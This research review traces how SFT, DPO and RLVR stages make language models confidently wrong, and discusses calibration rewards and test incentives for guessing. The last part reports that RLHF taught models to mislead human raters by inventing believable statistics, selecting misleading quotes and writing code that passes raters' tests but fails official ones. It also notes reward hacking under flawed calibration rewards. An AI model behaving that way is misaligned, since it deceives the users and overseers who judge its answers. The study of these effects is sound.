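Researchers can trace confident errors to particular training stages in Tülu 3 because its published checkpoints include a copy of the model saved after each stage. Huang and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter line, which runs from the base model Llama 3.1 8B through SFT and DPO to RLVR. They asked all four checkpoints the same 22,267 factual questions and counted each one's high-confidence wrong answers.

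The questions came from TriviaQA (9,758) and PopQA (12,509), which includes many obscure people and places. The models always generated the most probable next token, and a program checked each answer against a list of accepted names. An answer counted as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95.

### Confident errors at each stage

The first two columns give shares of all questions.

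| Checkpoint | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Number of confident errors | Accuracy of confident answers | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.49% | 0.28% | 63 | 96% | 3.625 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 258 | 92% | 2.818 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 621 | 88% | 2.150 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 852 | 87% | 1.936 |

Between the base model and the final RLVR checkpoint, confident errors increased about 14-fold, and confident correct answers became almost four times as common. The share of confident answers that were correct fell from 96% (6.49 / (6.49 + 0.28)) to 87% (24.62 / (24.62 + 3.83)). A system that accepted every confident answer would therefore be wrong about once in 24 answers with the base model and once in seven with the final one, but it would answer 28% of the questions instead of 7%.

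Comparing the final model's 87% accuracy with the 95% threshold also overstates its overconfidence. The answers were about three tokens long, and a three-token answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.95 has a total probability of only 0.95³, or 0.86. All the confident answers are at or above roughly that level, so the final model is probably still overconfident about them, but by much less than eight points. The SFT checkpoint, at 92%, may not be overconfident about them. Huang and colleagues don't report ECE for these checkpoints, which would have settled the question.

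First-token entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible first tokens of an answer. Raising e to the power of this entropy gives the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. That number was 38 for the base model, 17 after SFT, 9 after DPO and 7 after RLVR.

Which stage contributed most depends on the measure. DPO added the most confident errors, 363, compared with 195 for SFT and 231 for RLVR. But SFT increased them by the largest factor, about 4, and lowered entropy the most. SFT may also have brought many answers close to the 0.95 threshold, so that a small further rise during DPO took them over it.

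The added confident answers were less accurate with each successive stage. SFT increased confident right answers by 6.76 percentage points and confident wrong ones by 0.88, so about 12% of the net increase was wrong. The wrong share was 17% for DPO and 24% for RLVR. Sharpening would produce this pattern because it pushes the most probable answers over the threshold first, and the less probable answers that follow are more often wrong.

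### The raters' part in the rise

Confident errors began to rise during supervised finetuning, before any training on preference pairs, and kept rising during RLVR, when a program checked the answers. These two stages account for 54% of the increase, so raters' approval at the DPO stage can't explain all of it.

Raters' tastes might still have influenced the other stages indirectly. Developers often take SFT examples from other chat models, which may already have learned those tastes. RLVR started from a model that DPO had changed, and Huang and colleagues had no checkpoint that went straight from SFT to RLVR, so their results don't show how much RLVR would have added by itself.

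Most or all of the raters at the DPO stage were AI models. *Tülu 3* includes the instructions for an AI judge, which told it to rate answers by given criteria and explain each rating. Huang and colleagues also tested a second line of models, whose final model, described in *Zephyr* (2023), was trained with DPO on AI feedback. An AI judge may have learned from people to prefer confident answers, but tests of these two lines of models can't show whether it did.

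Raters, whether human or AI, don't normally see token probabilities when they compare two answers, so they don't choose an answer because the model gave it a high probability. They can reward confident wording, and training on that choice may make the wording more probable. Huang and colleagues suggest that human preferences for assertive answers interact with the DPO loss to cause the problem, but they cite earlier work for those preferences and don't test them.

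They also found that chat models made confident errors most often on fairly obscure subjects. This could reflect selective persuasion, since raters would find mistakes on those subjects hardest to spot, but a uniform rise in confidence could produce the same result because models know less about them.

### Long answers distort the measure

In the Zephyr line, confident errors fell from 186 in the base model, Mistral 7B, to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The base model's answers were about three tokens long, while the SFT model wrote sentences of around eleven tokens. Because a sentence can be phrased many ways, ordinary words such as "the" and "official" often had probabilities of 0.70 to 0.85, which lowered the average token probability. The fall in confident errors therefore doesn't show that SFT made the model less confident. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made slightly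 more confident errors than the base model, 1,473 compared with 1,341.

Length can also have the opposite effect. Wrong answers from the DPO model averaged 41 tokens. If the token that decides such an answer has a probability of only 0.2 but each of the other 40 has a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is still 0.95, so the answer would count as confident despite the model's uncertainty about the deciding token.

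To avoid this problem, Huang and colleagues use first-token entropy, which fell from 3.15 to 1.98 after SFT and to 0.70 after DPO. But a full sentence often starts with "The" rather than the answer, so low entropy may only reflect a predictable opening word. The Tülu 3 comparison is more reliable because its answers stayed about three tokens long throughout.

### Conflicting figures for the same model

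The paper's tables give three different counts of the confident errors Llama 3.1 8B made before post-training, though all three are supposed to cover the same questions. The count is 63 in the comparison by stage, 38 in the main comparison of base and chat models, and 23 when the breakdown by question set is added up. The 852 confident errors after RLVR are a 14-fold, 22-fold or 37-fold increase, depending on which count is right.

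The disagreement about accuracy is more serious. In the main comparison, the base model answered 55.3% of the questions correctly and Meta's own chat version 45.6%. The breakdown by question set implies about 39% and 51%, so post-training lowers accuracy by about ten points in one table and raises it by about twelve in the other. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Changes in the prompt or in how the program recognized correct answers could have caused it.

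The direction of the main result still holds, but the exact multiples are much less reliable. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy among confident answers falls from 97% to 89% in the main comparison and from nearly 100% to 94% in the breakdown. Confident errors also increase in all five pairs of base and chat models in the main comparison. The base models make between 38 and 104 each, while the chat models make between 560 and 2,061. Two annotators checked 500 of the chat models' confident errors and confirmed 493 as factual mistakes, so faulty scoring of right answers can't account for the increase.

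### How much the chat template adds

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the chat template caused the rise. They counted confident errors in three base models and their chat versions, with and without the template.

| Model | Base version | Chat version, no template | Chat version, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

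They conclude that changes to the model itself account for most of the overconfidence, but their figures only partly support this. Removing the template eliminated 49% of the added confident errors for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. Without the template, the Llama model still made six times as many confident errors as its base version, and adding the template multiplied that number by almost six. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who used multiple-choice questions, found a much smaller average effect.

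Without the template, the base models received an instruction to answer with only a name, followed by two solved examples, while the chat models received just the question, although the paper describes the prompts as identical. Some of the apparent effect of the template may therefore come from the missing instruction and examples.

It isn't clear from the paper which prompts the Tülu 3 checkpoints received. If the prompt format changed between the base model and the SFT model, that could account for some of the first increase, from 63 to 258. The later increases are easier to attribute to training if the three post-trained checkpoints all had the same format.

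### Why SFT can lead to more confident errors

SFT doesn't always damage calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), Qwen3 4B stayed well calibrated after SFT on correct answers, while DPO and reinforcement learning on the same data worsened its calibration. No rater chose between the answers in the DPO pairs. The correct answer was always preferred, and the rejected one was a random wrong label or, for trivia and mathematics, an empty string. DPO can evidently cause overconfidence even when answers aren't preferred for sounding confident.

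This agrees with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues that the cross-entropy loss protects calibration, but that protection applies to questions like those in the training data. General SFT teaches a model to write whole replies to all sorts of requests, including replies with facts it never learned, and obscure trivia questions differ from that training data.

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the effect of such unknown facts. They split the example answers in an SFT dataset into separate claims, wrote five questions about each claim and had the base model Qwen3 4B answer each question twice. They classed a claim as known if at least two questions had an answer that supported it and no more than two had one that contradicted it. They then trained three models on the same prompts, keeping only known claims, only unknown claims or an equal mix of both.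 All three training sets also included the same 302 refusals.

When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on known claims refused 214 times, while the one trained on unknown claims refused 4 times. Wikipedia supported 52% of the claims in the first model's biographies and 39% of those in the second's. The model trained on the mixture did almost as badly as the one trained on unknown claims. The training sets contained the same number of refusals, but these were evidently not enough to make a model refuse when it lacked the information if its other training examples contained unknown claims.

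The answers with only unknown claims were unavoidably somewhat shorter, and the researchers measured errors and refusals rather than confidence. Still, the experiment shows how SFT could contribute to confident errors without any preference for assertiveness, by teaching the model to give an answer of the expected form whether or not it has the facts.

### Stage-by-stage results from other models

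*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures a model's branching factor, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens it chooses among at each step. OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, also has published checkpoints. In story writing, SFT reduced the 7-billion-parameter model's branching factor by 42.3% and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, reducing its branching factor by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for SFT.

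Another set of checkpoints, from the open-source RLHFlow project, allowed a comparison of two kinds of preference training from the same starting point. SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO and PPO both lowered it further, to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's new answers preserved more variety.

Stories have no right answer, so a lower branching factor on them doesn't count as overconfidence. Some of the drop may only be stylistic. In one test, a small chat model supplied single words where a large base model was unsure, mostly early in the answer, and the base model's later choices became narrower. The chat models also used their templates and the base models didn't, so the SFT figures may partly reflect the format.

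Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that the training data can determine which stage reduces diversity most. They sampled 16 answers per prompt from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" version, which learned from the reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT and another 4% during DPO. The "Instruct" version had more varied training data and lost 38% during SFT and 23% during DPO. Its SFT stage started from the Think model after SFT, so that stage recovered some of the diversity the Think model had lost.

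Losing diversity can be an improvement if the model stops giving wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute most of the diversity loss on a test of programming problems to fewer wrong answers. On a test of following instructions, most of the loss remained when they compared only correct outputs. Their results, like those for OLMo 2, suggest that the order seen in Tülu 3 comes from its training recipe and is not a general ranking of SFT and DPO.

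### When DPO teaches a model to refuse

DPO can also make a model decline more questions. Becker and colleagues ran their biography test on the published checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B Instruct.

| Checkpoint | Refusals out of 500 | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| After DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| After RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

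After DPO, the model refused 40% of the requests but made more supported claims in total, because the biographies it wrote were longer and more accurate. The number of unsupported claims, estimated from these figures, fell from about 10,500 to 6,200, and then to 4,500 after RLVR. On a broader set of 500 subjects, refusals rose only from 7 to 29, and the share of supported claims hardly changed.

The preference pairs may explain the refusals. For the Think version, *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. The Instruct version used the same pool of prompts, along with pairs judged by a GPT model. If the larger model's answers admitted ignorance where the smaller model's gave an invented life story, DPO would have rewarded the admission. Becker and colleagues didn't examine the pairs,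 so this is a guess. If it is right, DPO's effect on honesty depends on what the preferred answers contain.

These results don't contradict the rise in confident errors in Tülu 3. The two tests used different models, and Becker and colleagues didn't measure token probabilities. A model can learn to decline more questions and still become more certain of the answers it gives.

A model may abandon an answer even when it gave that answer high token probability. Huang and colleagues asked the Tülu 3 DPO checkpoint to review its confident answers and allowed it to reply "I do not know". It abandoned 99.5% of the wrong answers and 98.1% of the right ones.

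### What the hidden layers still distinguish

Huang and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations, to tell 2,000 confident right answers from 2,000 confident wrong ones in Mistral 7B. Before DPO, the probes had an AUROC of 0.75 in the middle of the network and 0.81 near the end. After ten passes of DPO over the same preference pairs, the figures were 0.77 and 0.80. Long preference training therefore left confident right and wrong answers about as easy to tell apart from the activations as before.

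The model's output predicted errors less well. Among confident answers from Mistral's chat version, ranking by the answer's probability gave an AUROC of 0.66. Drawing ten new answers and checking how often they agreed gave 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the model usually repeated the same mistake.

Part of the probes' success may come from recognizing the kind of question. In the paper's breakdown for this model, 72% of the confident errors were on PopQA questions, compared with 50% of the confident right answers. If the samples had the same mix, a classifier that only recognized the question set would reach 0.61. The starting model is also hard to identify, because the paper labels it "Base" but elsewhere uses that name for both the true base model and the chat version before further DPO.

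A sign that an answer is wrong also doesn't mean that the model has stored the right one. When Mistral was confidently wrong on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 42 among all possible tokens. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known subjects, that token typically ranked higher, with a median of 6.

### Limiting the push of DPO

Huang and colleagues also changed the DPO loss to prevent extreme probabilities. Ordinary DPO weights each pair's gradient in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^u), where u is β times the margin, the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. This factor never reaches zero, but it falls from 0.5 at u = 0 to 0.018 at u = 4, so a short training run may not drive probabilities to extremes.

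Their method puts a ceiling on u:

ceiling = M₀ · exp(−γH / ln V)

H is the entropy of the starting model's first-token distribution, V is its vocabulary size, and M₀ and γ are constants. Once a pair reaches the ceiling, it stops affecting the model. The ceiling is lower for prompts on which the starting model was unsure.

They tested this on Mistral's chat version with 3,000 preference pairs. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training. One pass of ordinary DPO raised this to 1,630, while one pass with the ceiling lowered it to 1,591. After eight passes, the model made 2,409 confident errors with ordinary DPO, at 43.8% accuracy, and 1,559 with the ceiling, at 47.6% accuracy. The paper's headline reduction of 35% comes from this eighth pass, so it mainly shows that a ceiling limits the harm of training for too long on a small dataset.

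Overall calibration got worse even with the ceiling. Between the first and tenth passes, ECE rose from 0.28 to 0.36 with the ceiling and to 0.41 without it. A fixed ceiling worked almost as well as one that varied with entropy. In a one-pass pilot with 2,000 questions, the model made 142 confident errors with the fixed ceiling and 138 with the best variable one, compared with 153 after ordinary DPO and 140 before training.

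The same experiments include a rough comparison of human and AI raters. Most runs used pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI model, but one used 3,000 pairs from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people had chosen the better answers. One pass of ordinary DPO on the human choices produced 1,718 confident errors, compared with 1,630 for the AI-labelled pairs. But ECE rose less with the human choices (from 0.357 to 0.362) than with the AI labels (to 0.377). The two datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the raters may not have caused either difference. To isolate the raters' effect, researchers would need to have people and an AI model label the same pairs, then train the same model on each set of labels.

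## Overconfidence after training without raters

Removing the raters tests their role more directly. In RLVR, a program checks the answers, so assertiveness can't persuade a rater. The RLVR stage of Tülu 3 added confident errors, but it came after SFT and DPO. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) applied RLVR directly to Qwen2.5 7B, a base model with no preference training.

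### Correctness rewards and stated confidence

The researchers trained one copy of the model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had to guess. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 1 and anything else earned 0. They then tested each copy on the kind of question it was trained on and on unfamiliar question sets, and asked it to state its confidence.

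The table shows the ECE of the stated confidence, with accuracy in brackets. The last row is for a method that adds a calibration term to the reward.

| Training | HotpotQA | Other sets, after HotpotQA training | Mathematics | Other sets, after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.53 (40%) | 0.40 (53%) | 0.39 (56%) | 0.45 (48%) |
| Correctness reward | 0.37 (63%) | 0.46 (54%) | 0.26 (73%) | 0.49 (53%) |
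| Correctness and calibration | 0.03 (62%) | 0.21 (56%) | 0.10 (73%) | 0.25 (51%) |

In MIT News' *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, co-author Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning "actively hurts" calibration. The figures support this only for unfamiliar questions. On the kinds of question used in training, expected calibration error (ECE) fell because accuracy rose.

But stated confidence rose in both cases. Adding ECE and accuracy gives an average confidence of about 93% for the base model on HotpotQA and 100% after training. The trained model's AUROC of 0.50 and Brier score of 0.37 are also exactly what a model would get if it were right 63% of the time and always claimed to be certain.

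The base model was right only 40% of the time despite its stated confidence of 93%, so high stated confidence evidently doesn't require any post-training, let alone raters. The size of the later increase depends partly on the prompt. When Damani and colleagues told the HotpotQA model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a number, its ECE on unfamiliar sets fell from 0.46 to 0.39, about the same as the base model's.

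### What the reward pays for

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the model earns 0.30 on average whether it states 30% confidence, 95% confidence or no confidence level. Saying "I don't know" earns 0, so the reward favours guessing. In the experiment, the models trained this way didn't state a confidence level during training, so the reward couldn't correct their stated confidence.

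The calibration method, called RLCR, subtracts a Brier penalty:

reward = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the model has a 30% chance and states 30%, it earns 0.3 × (1 − 0.49) − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09 on average. If it states 95%, it earns −0.33. For any chance p of being right, the expected reward is:

p² − (q − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. The reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove both properties. PPO-C, the corrected reward that Leng and colleagues tested, instead favours confidence scores at the ends of the scale.

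RLCR gives a model a reason to label its guesses as guesses, but not to withhold them. An answer with a 30% chance of being correct, stated with 30% confidence, receives an average reward of 0.09, while "I don't know" with zero confidence receives 0.

RLCR lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point and raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model did more than lower its confidence in every answer. Most of the gain in calibration came from the reward. The RLCR model's ECE was 0.09 without the written analysis of uncertainty, while using the analysis without the new reward gave an ECE of 0.34. On unfamiliar questions the RLCR model remained overconfident, and its confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

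### What pushes confidence up

A reward that ignores confidence explains why nothing corrects an overconfident model, but not why its confidence rises. *Know When You're Wrong* proposes that confidence measured by token probabilities rises because maximizing reward teaches a model to concentrate probability on whatever scores best, instead of matching the frequencies in its training data as imitation does.

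Suppose a training set contains many questions that the model can't tell apart, and the answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. SFT loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 70%. Under a correctness reward, a model that answers A with probability x gets an average reward of 0.7x + 0.3(1 − x), or 0.3 + 0.4x, which is highest at x = 1. The model that maximizes this reward always answers A, with a token probability of 100%, and is right 70% of the time. A penalty for moving away from the starting model would limit this, but Damani and colleagues trained without one.

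Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, go further and claim to prove that the best model under a correctness reward always assigns probability 1 to a single response. This claim is too strong, because a model that splits its probability among several correct responses earns the same reward. A model that is always right and always certain is also perfectly calibrated. But as Ma and colleagues also argue, the model is overconfident when its certainty carries over to questions it gets wrong.

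They trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that has the model answer each question several times and rewards each answer relative to the group's average. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to over 0.98 during training. An error measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so accuracy didn't rise as much as confidence.

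It is unclear which kind of confidence the figures measure. The paper defines token-based confidence as the product of the token probabilities in a response, but for a long solution that product would normally be close to zero. The figures are probably either token-based confidence for a shorter span, such as the final answer, or confidence levels the model stated as numbers.

RLVR can also make a model worse at ranking its own answers. In *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each mathematics question and checked whether the right ones had higher average token probabilities than the wrong ones. During GRPO training, accuracy rose while this ranking steadily got worse. They suggest that the model overfits easy questions, which makes both right and wrong answers more probable. They prove only that GRPO isn't guaranteed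 to improve the ranking, not that it must damage it.

This result complicates the test of whether one simple correction removes most of the overconfidence. A rule that lowers every confidence value but keeps their order can't fix a bad ranking. Training without raters can also cause such a correction to fail, so its failure isn't evidence that a model has learned to persuade anyone.

Sharpening also doesn't fully explain stated confidence, which is a separate piece of generated text. In the HotpotQA experiment, the average token probability of the model's answer was as overconfident as its stated number, with an ECE of 0.36. But token probability was better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.72, while the stated number was at chance, with 0.50.

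### Choosing the direction of the error

Developers can make a model lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence by changing the reward. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) arranges several rewards on a spectrum. The table applies four of the paper's formulas to a model with a 70% chance of being right and shows how much expected reward the model loses by overstating or understating that chance.

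| Reward | Loss from claiming 90% | Loss from claiming 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Correctness and Brier | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with rewards from across the spectrum. The correctness-only reward generally left the models most overconfident, and the overconfidence shrank as the reward moved towards the other end of the spectrum. The exception was Qwen3 4B on a difficult mathematics set, where many answers had an invalid format. Since the correctness-only reward is neutral in theory, the overconfidence must come from confidence the models already had or from something else in the training, such as sharpening.

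A badly weighted calibration term can train a model to give wrong answers even when it could give correct ones. With a Brier penalty and no reward for correctness, Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy fell to nearly zero, because a wrong answer with zero confidence gets a perfect calibration score. If the correctness reward is kept but the Brier penalty is doubled, a model that reports its true probability of being correct, p, has an expected reward of p(2p − 1). This is negative when p is below one half, so a wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores zero, is rewarded more. On the modified HotpotQA, doubling the penalty lowered accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones.

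Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking. In some cases the model answered "Unknown" with zero confidence, which may be what a user wants from a model that would probably be wrong. Whether that answer counts as a failure depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR itself reduces accuracy. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss on the kinds of question used in training. Tan and colleagues found losses of about two percentage points on one mathematics set and little loss elsewhere, while Ma and colleagues found a noticeable drop on competition problems. Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy conflicts with improving calibration in an overconfident model, because the changes that raise accuracy also tend to raise confidence. The proof by Damani and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it describes the best possible outcome,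 not how training proceeds.

To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues reward the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for calibration, and apply each reward only to the corresponding tokens. This lowered Qwen3 8B's average ECE across five mathematics tests from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching the accuracy of ordinary GRPO.

### When supervised fine-tuning improves calibration

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with SFT on the correct labels of multiple-choice and content-moderation questions. It measured the token probability of the model's final decision. The table shows ECE, with accuracy in brackets, on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA after training on 500 of its questions.

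| Training | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.30 (67%) | 0.21 (77%) | 0.17 (81%) |
| SFT on labels | 0.07 (69%) | 0.09 (79%) | 0.06 (81%) |
| GRPO | 0.24 (74%) | 0.17 (82%) | 0.15 (84%) |

GRPO reduced ECE a little, but only because accuracy rose. Average confidence started at 97% to 98% and rose by about one point. The paper calls the starting models "base", but *Know When You're Wrong* notes that Qwen3's training had already ended with GRPO. More GRPO had little room to raise confidence.

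Yaldiz and colleagues also examined why the probabilities were so extreme. They sampled 64 responses per question from the starting models, and in at least 94% of them the decision token had a probability above 0.99. They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, again with near certainty. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the decision token mainly reflects how clearly the reasoning names an option, not how likely that option is to be right.

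They conclude that GRPO can't improve calibration because there are no calibrated responses for it to reinforce. But even if such responses existed, a correctness reward would be the same for a right answer whether the model gave it 60% or 99% probability. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, since the GRPO models reasoned before deciding and the SFT models learned from labels alone.

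*Know When You're Wrong* found a similar pattern over seven tasks, using token probabilities for multiple-choice answers and yes-or-no self-assessments for open ones. SFT lowered Qwen3 4B's average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034. GRPO and DPO also lowered it, to 0.135 and 0.117, mostly by raising accuracy, so the paper's description of them as degrading calibration holds for ECE only in comparison with SFT. DPO did lower AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.785.

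The difference matters to a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 only increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to 31%, because few answers had confidence between those values. With the SFT model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

These improvements are compatible with the more confident errors that followed SFT in Tülu 3, because the two kinds of SFT teach different things. In SFT on decision labels, the training questions resemble the test questions, and each label is the right answer. A model that gives a wrong option 99% probability incurs a large loss, so it learns how often its choices are wrong.

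Chat data give the model no such feedback about obscure trivia. The experiment by Becker and colleagues suggests that training on these data can also teach the model to answer even when it lacks the facts.

The starting points also differed. Tülu 3's SFT began with a base model that made few confident errors, while the label experiments began with overconfident assistants. SFT could therefore make the base model more overconfident and the assistants less so.

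### Tests that reward guessing

Developers also compare models by their scores on public tests, which can favour guessing even when no training reward does. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave it only partial credit. Under right-or-wrong marking, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

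Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 50%, the model loses one point for a mistake. A guess with a 30% chance of being right scores −0.40 on average, so the model would score higher by abstaining.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 version of the work, tested four leading models of 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5 was right on 49% of them and scored 0.05 with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, which implies that it was wrong on 44% and abstained on only 7%. Telling it about the penalty raised its score to 0.18. With stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

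The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With no stated penalty, this lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its penalized score from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change. The experiment shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it has influenced developers' decisions.

### What the absence of raters can show

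Language models can become overconfident without raters. The best evidence is the experiment by Damani and colleagues, because their model went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The Qwen3 models are weaker evidence because they had already been through other post-training, which may have included preferences for confident answers.

Raters may still contribute to overconfidence. A reward model that penalizes hedges could add to the effect of a correctness reward, or produce overconfidence by itself. To measure the raters' share, researchers would have to train two copies of one base model on the same questions, rewarding one for correctness and the other according to raters' choices, and compare the changes in confidence.

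RLVR experiments also provide weak evidence about assertive wording. A program that checks only the final answer penalizes a refusal to answer, but it gives "I think it's 12" and "It's definitely 12" the same reward. The experiments measured stated numbers and token probabilities and didn't count hedges, so they can't explain why chat models hedge so little.

A language model can state an answer assertively even when it does not assign that answer a high probability. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The variation suggests that no single date had a very high probability, yet the model stated each one without hedging.

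Some automatic checks still use a rater, in the form of a language model. Language models grade some or all of the answers in four of the ten tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, and they warn that such graders may sometimes accept an incorrect bluff. If developers train with such a grader, a convincing wrong answer can again earn a reward.

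## Experiments on whether feedback teaches models to convince raters

If a convincing wrong answer can earn a reward, training should make a model's wrong answers more convincing. Wen and colleagues tested this on reading questions and programming problems by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

### More approval without more right answers

The reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. For programming, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments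 and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

The first of three training runs used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages. The second used one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. The third, on programming, used no reward model. In a pilot, the students had relied on a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

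The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Run | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

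Correctness barely changed in any of the runs. After the first run, the raters did worse than chance. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

The figures also show whether the added approval went to wrong or right answers. Each additional approval adds a rater error if the answer is wrong and removes one if it is right. If correctness stays the same, the rise in approved wrong answers is therefore half the sum of the changes in approval and rater errors, and the rise in approved right answers is half their difference. For programming, approved wrong answers rose by about 14 points as a share of all answers, and approved right answers didn't rise. With the Chatbot Arena reward, approved wrong answers rose by about 8 points and approved right ones by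 about 1. In the first run, approved wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approved right ones fell by about 5.

So nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers, although by a rough estimate the raters had been rejecting at least a third of the right ones. A style that made every answer equally more convincing would have raised approval of the right answers too. But this doesn't prove that the model treated its wrong answers differently. Before RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or irrelevant and so easy to reject, which means that training that improved every argument would have helped those most.

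Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness. These models gave correct answers more often after training, and raters' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the models' arguments stayed unconvincing and often left raters unsure. The misleading behaviour therefore depended on the reward, as the persuasion explanation predicts. The study did not compare more and less capable raters.

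### What the models learned to do

Most of the behaviours that misled people had little to do with confident wording. On the reading questions, the models invented evidence before and after RLHF, but what they invented afterwards was more believable. One rater who approved an answer about open-access journals gave its made-up statistics as a reason. The trained models also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, argued only one side and made logical errors that were harder to spot.

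Invented statistics make an answer sound authoritative, but in the examples Wen and colleagues print, the arguments from before and after RLHF open with the same mild hedge, "I think Answer B is right" (or A). The researchers didn't count hedges or strengtheners, so it is unknown whether the rest of the wording became more assertive.

The programs contained no confident wording to measure. After RLHF, the incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters found them hard to read and relied on testing instead. They also contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The earlier model's program failed the first test the rater wrote, though it passed 58.3% of the official ones.

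The persuasion explanation predicts that models will bluff where checking is hard. These models differed slightly in that they made their answers harder to check.

### A dispute about the reading experiment

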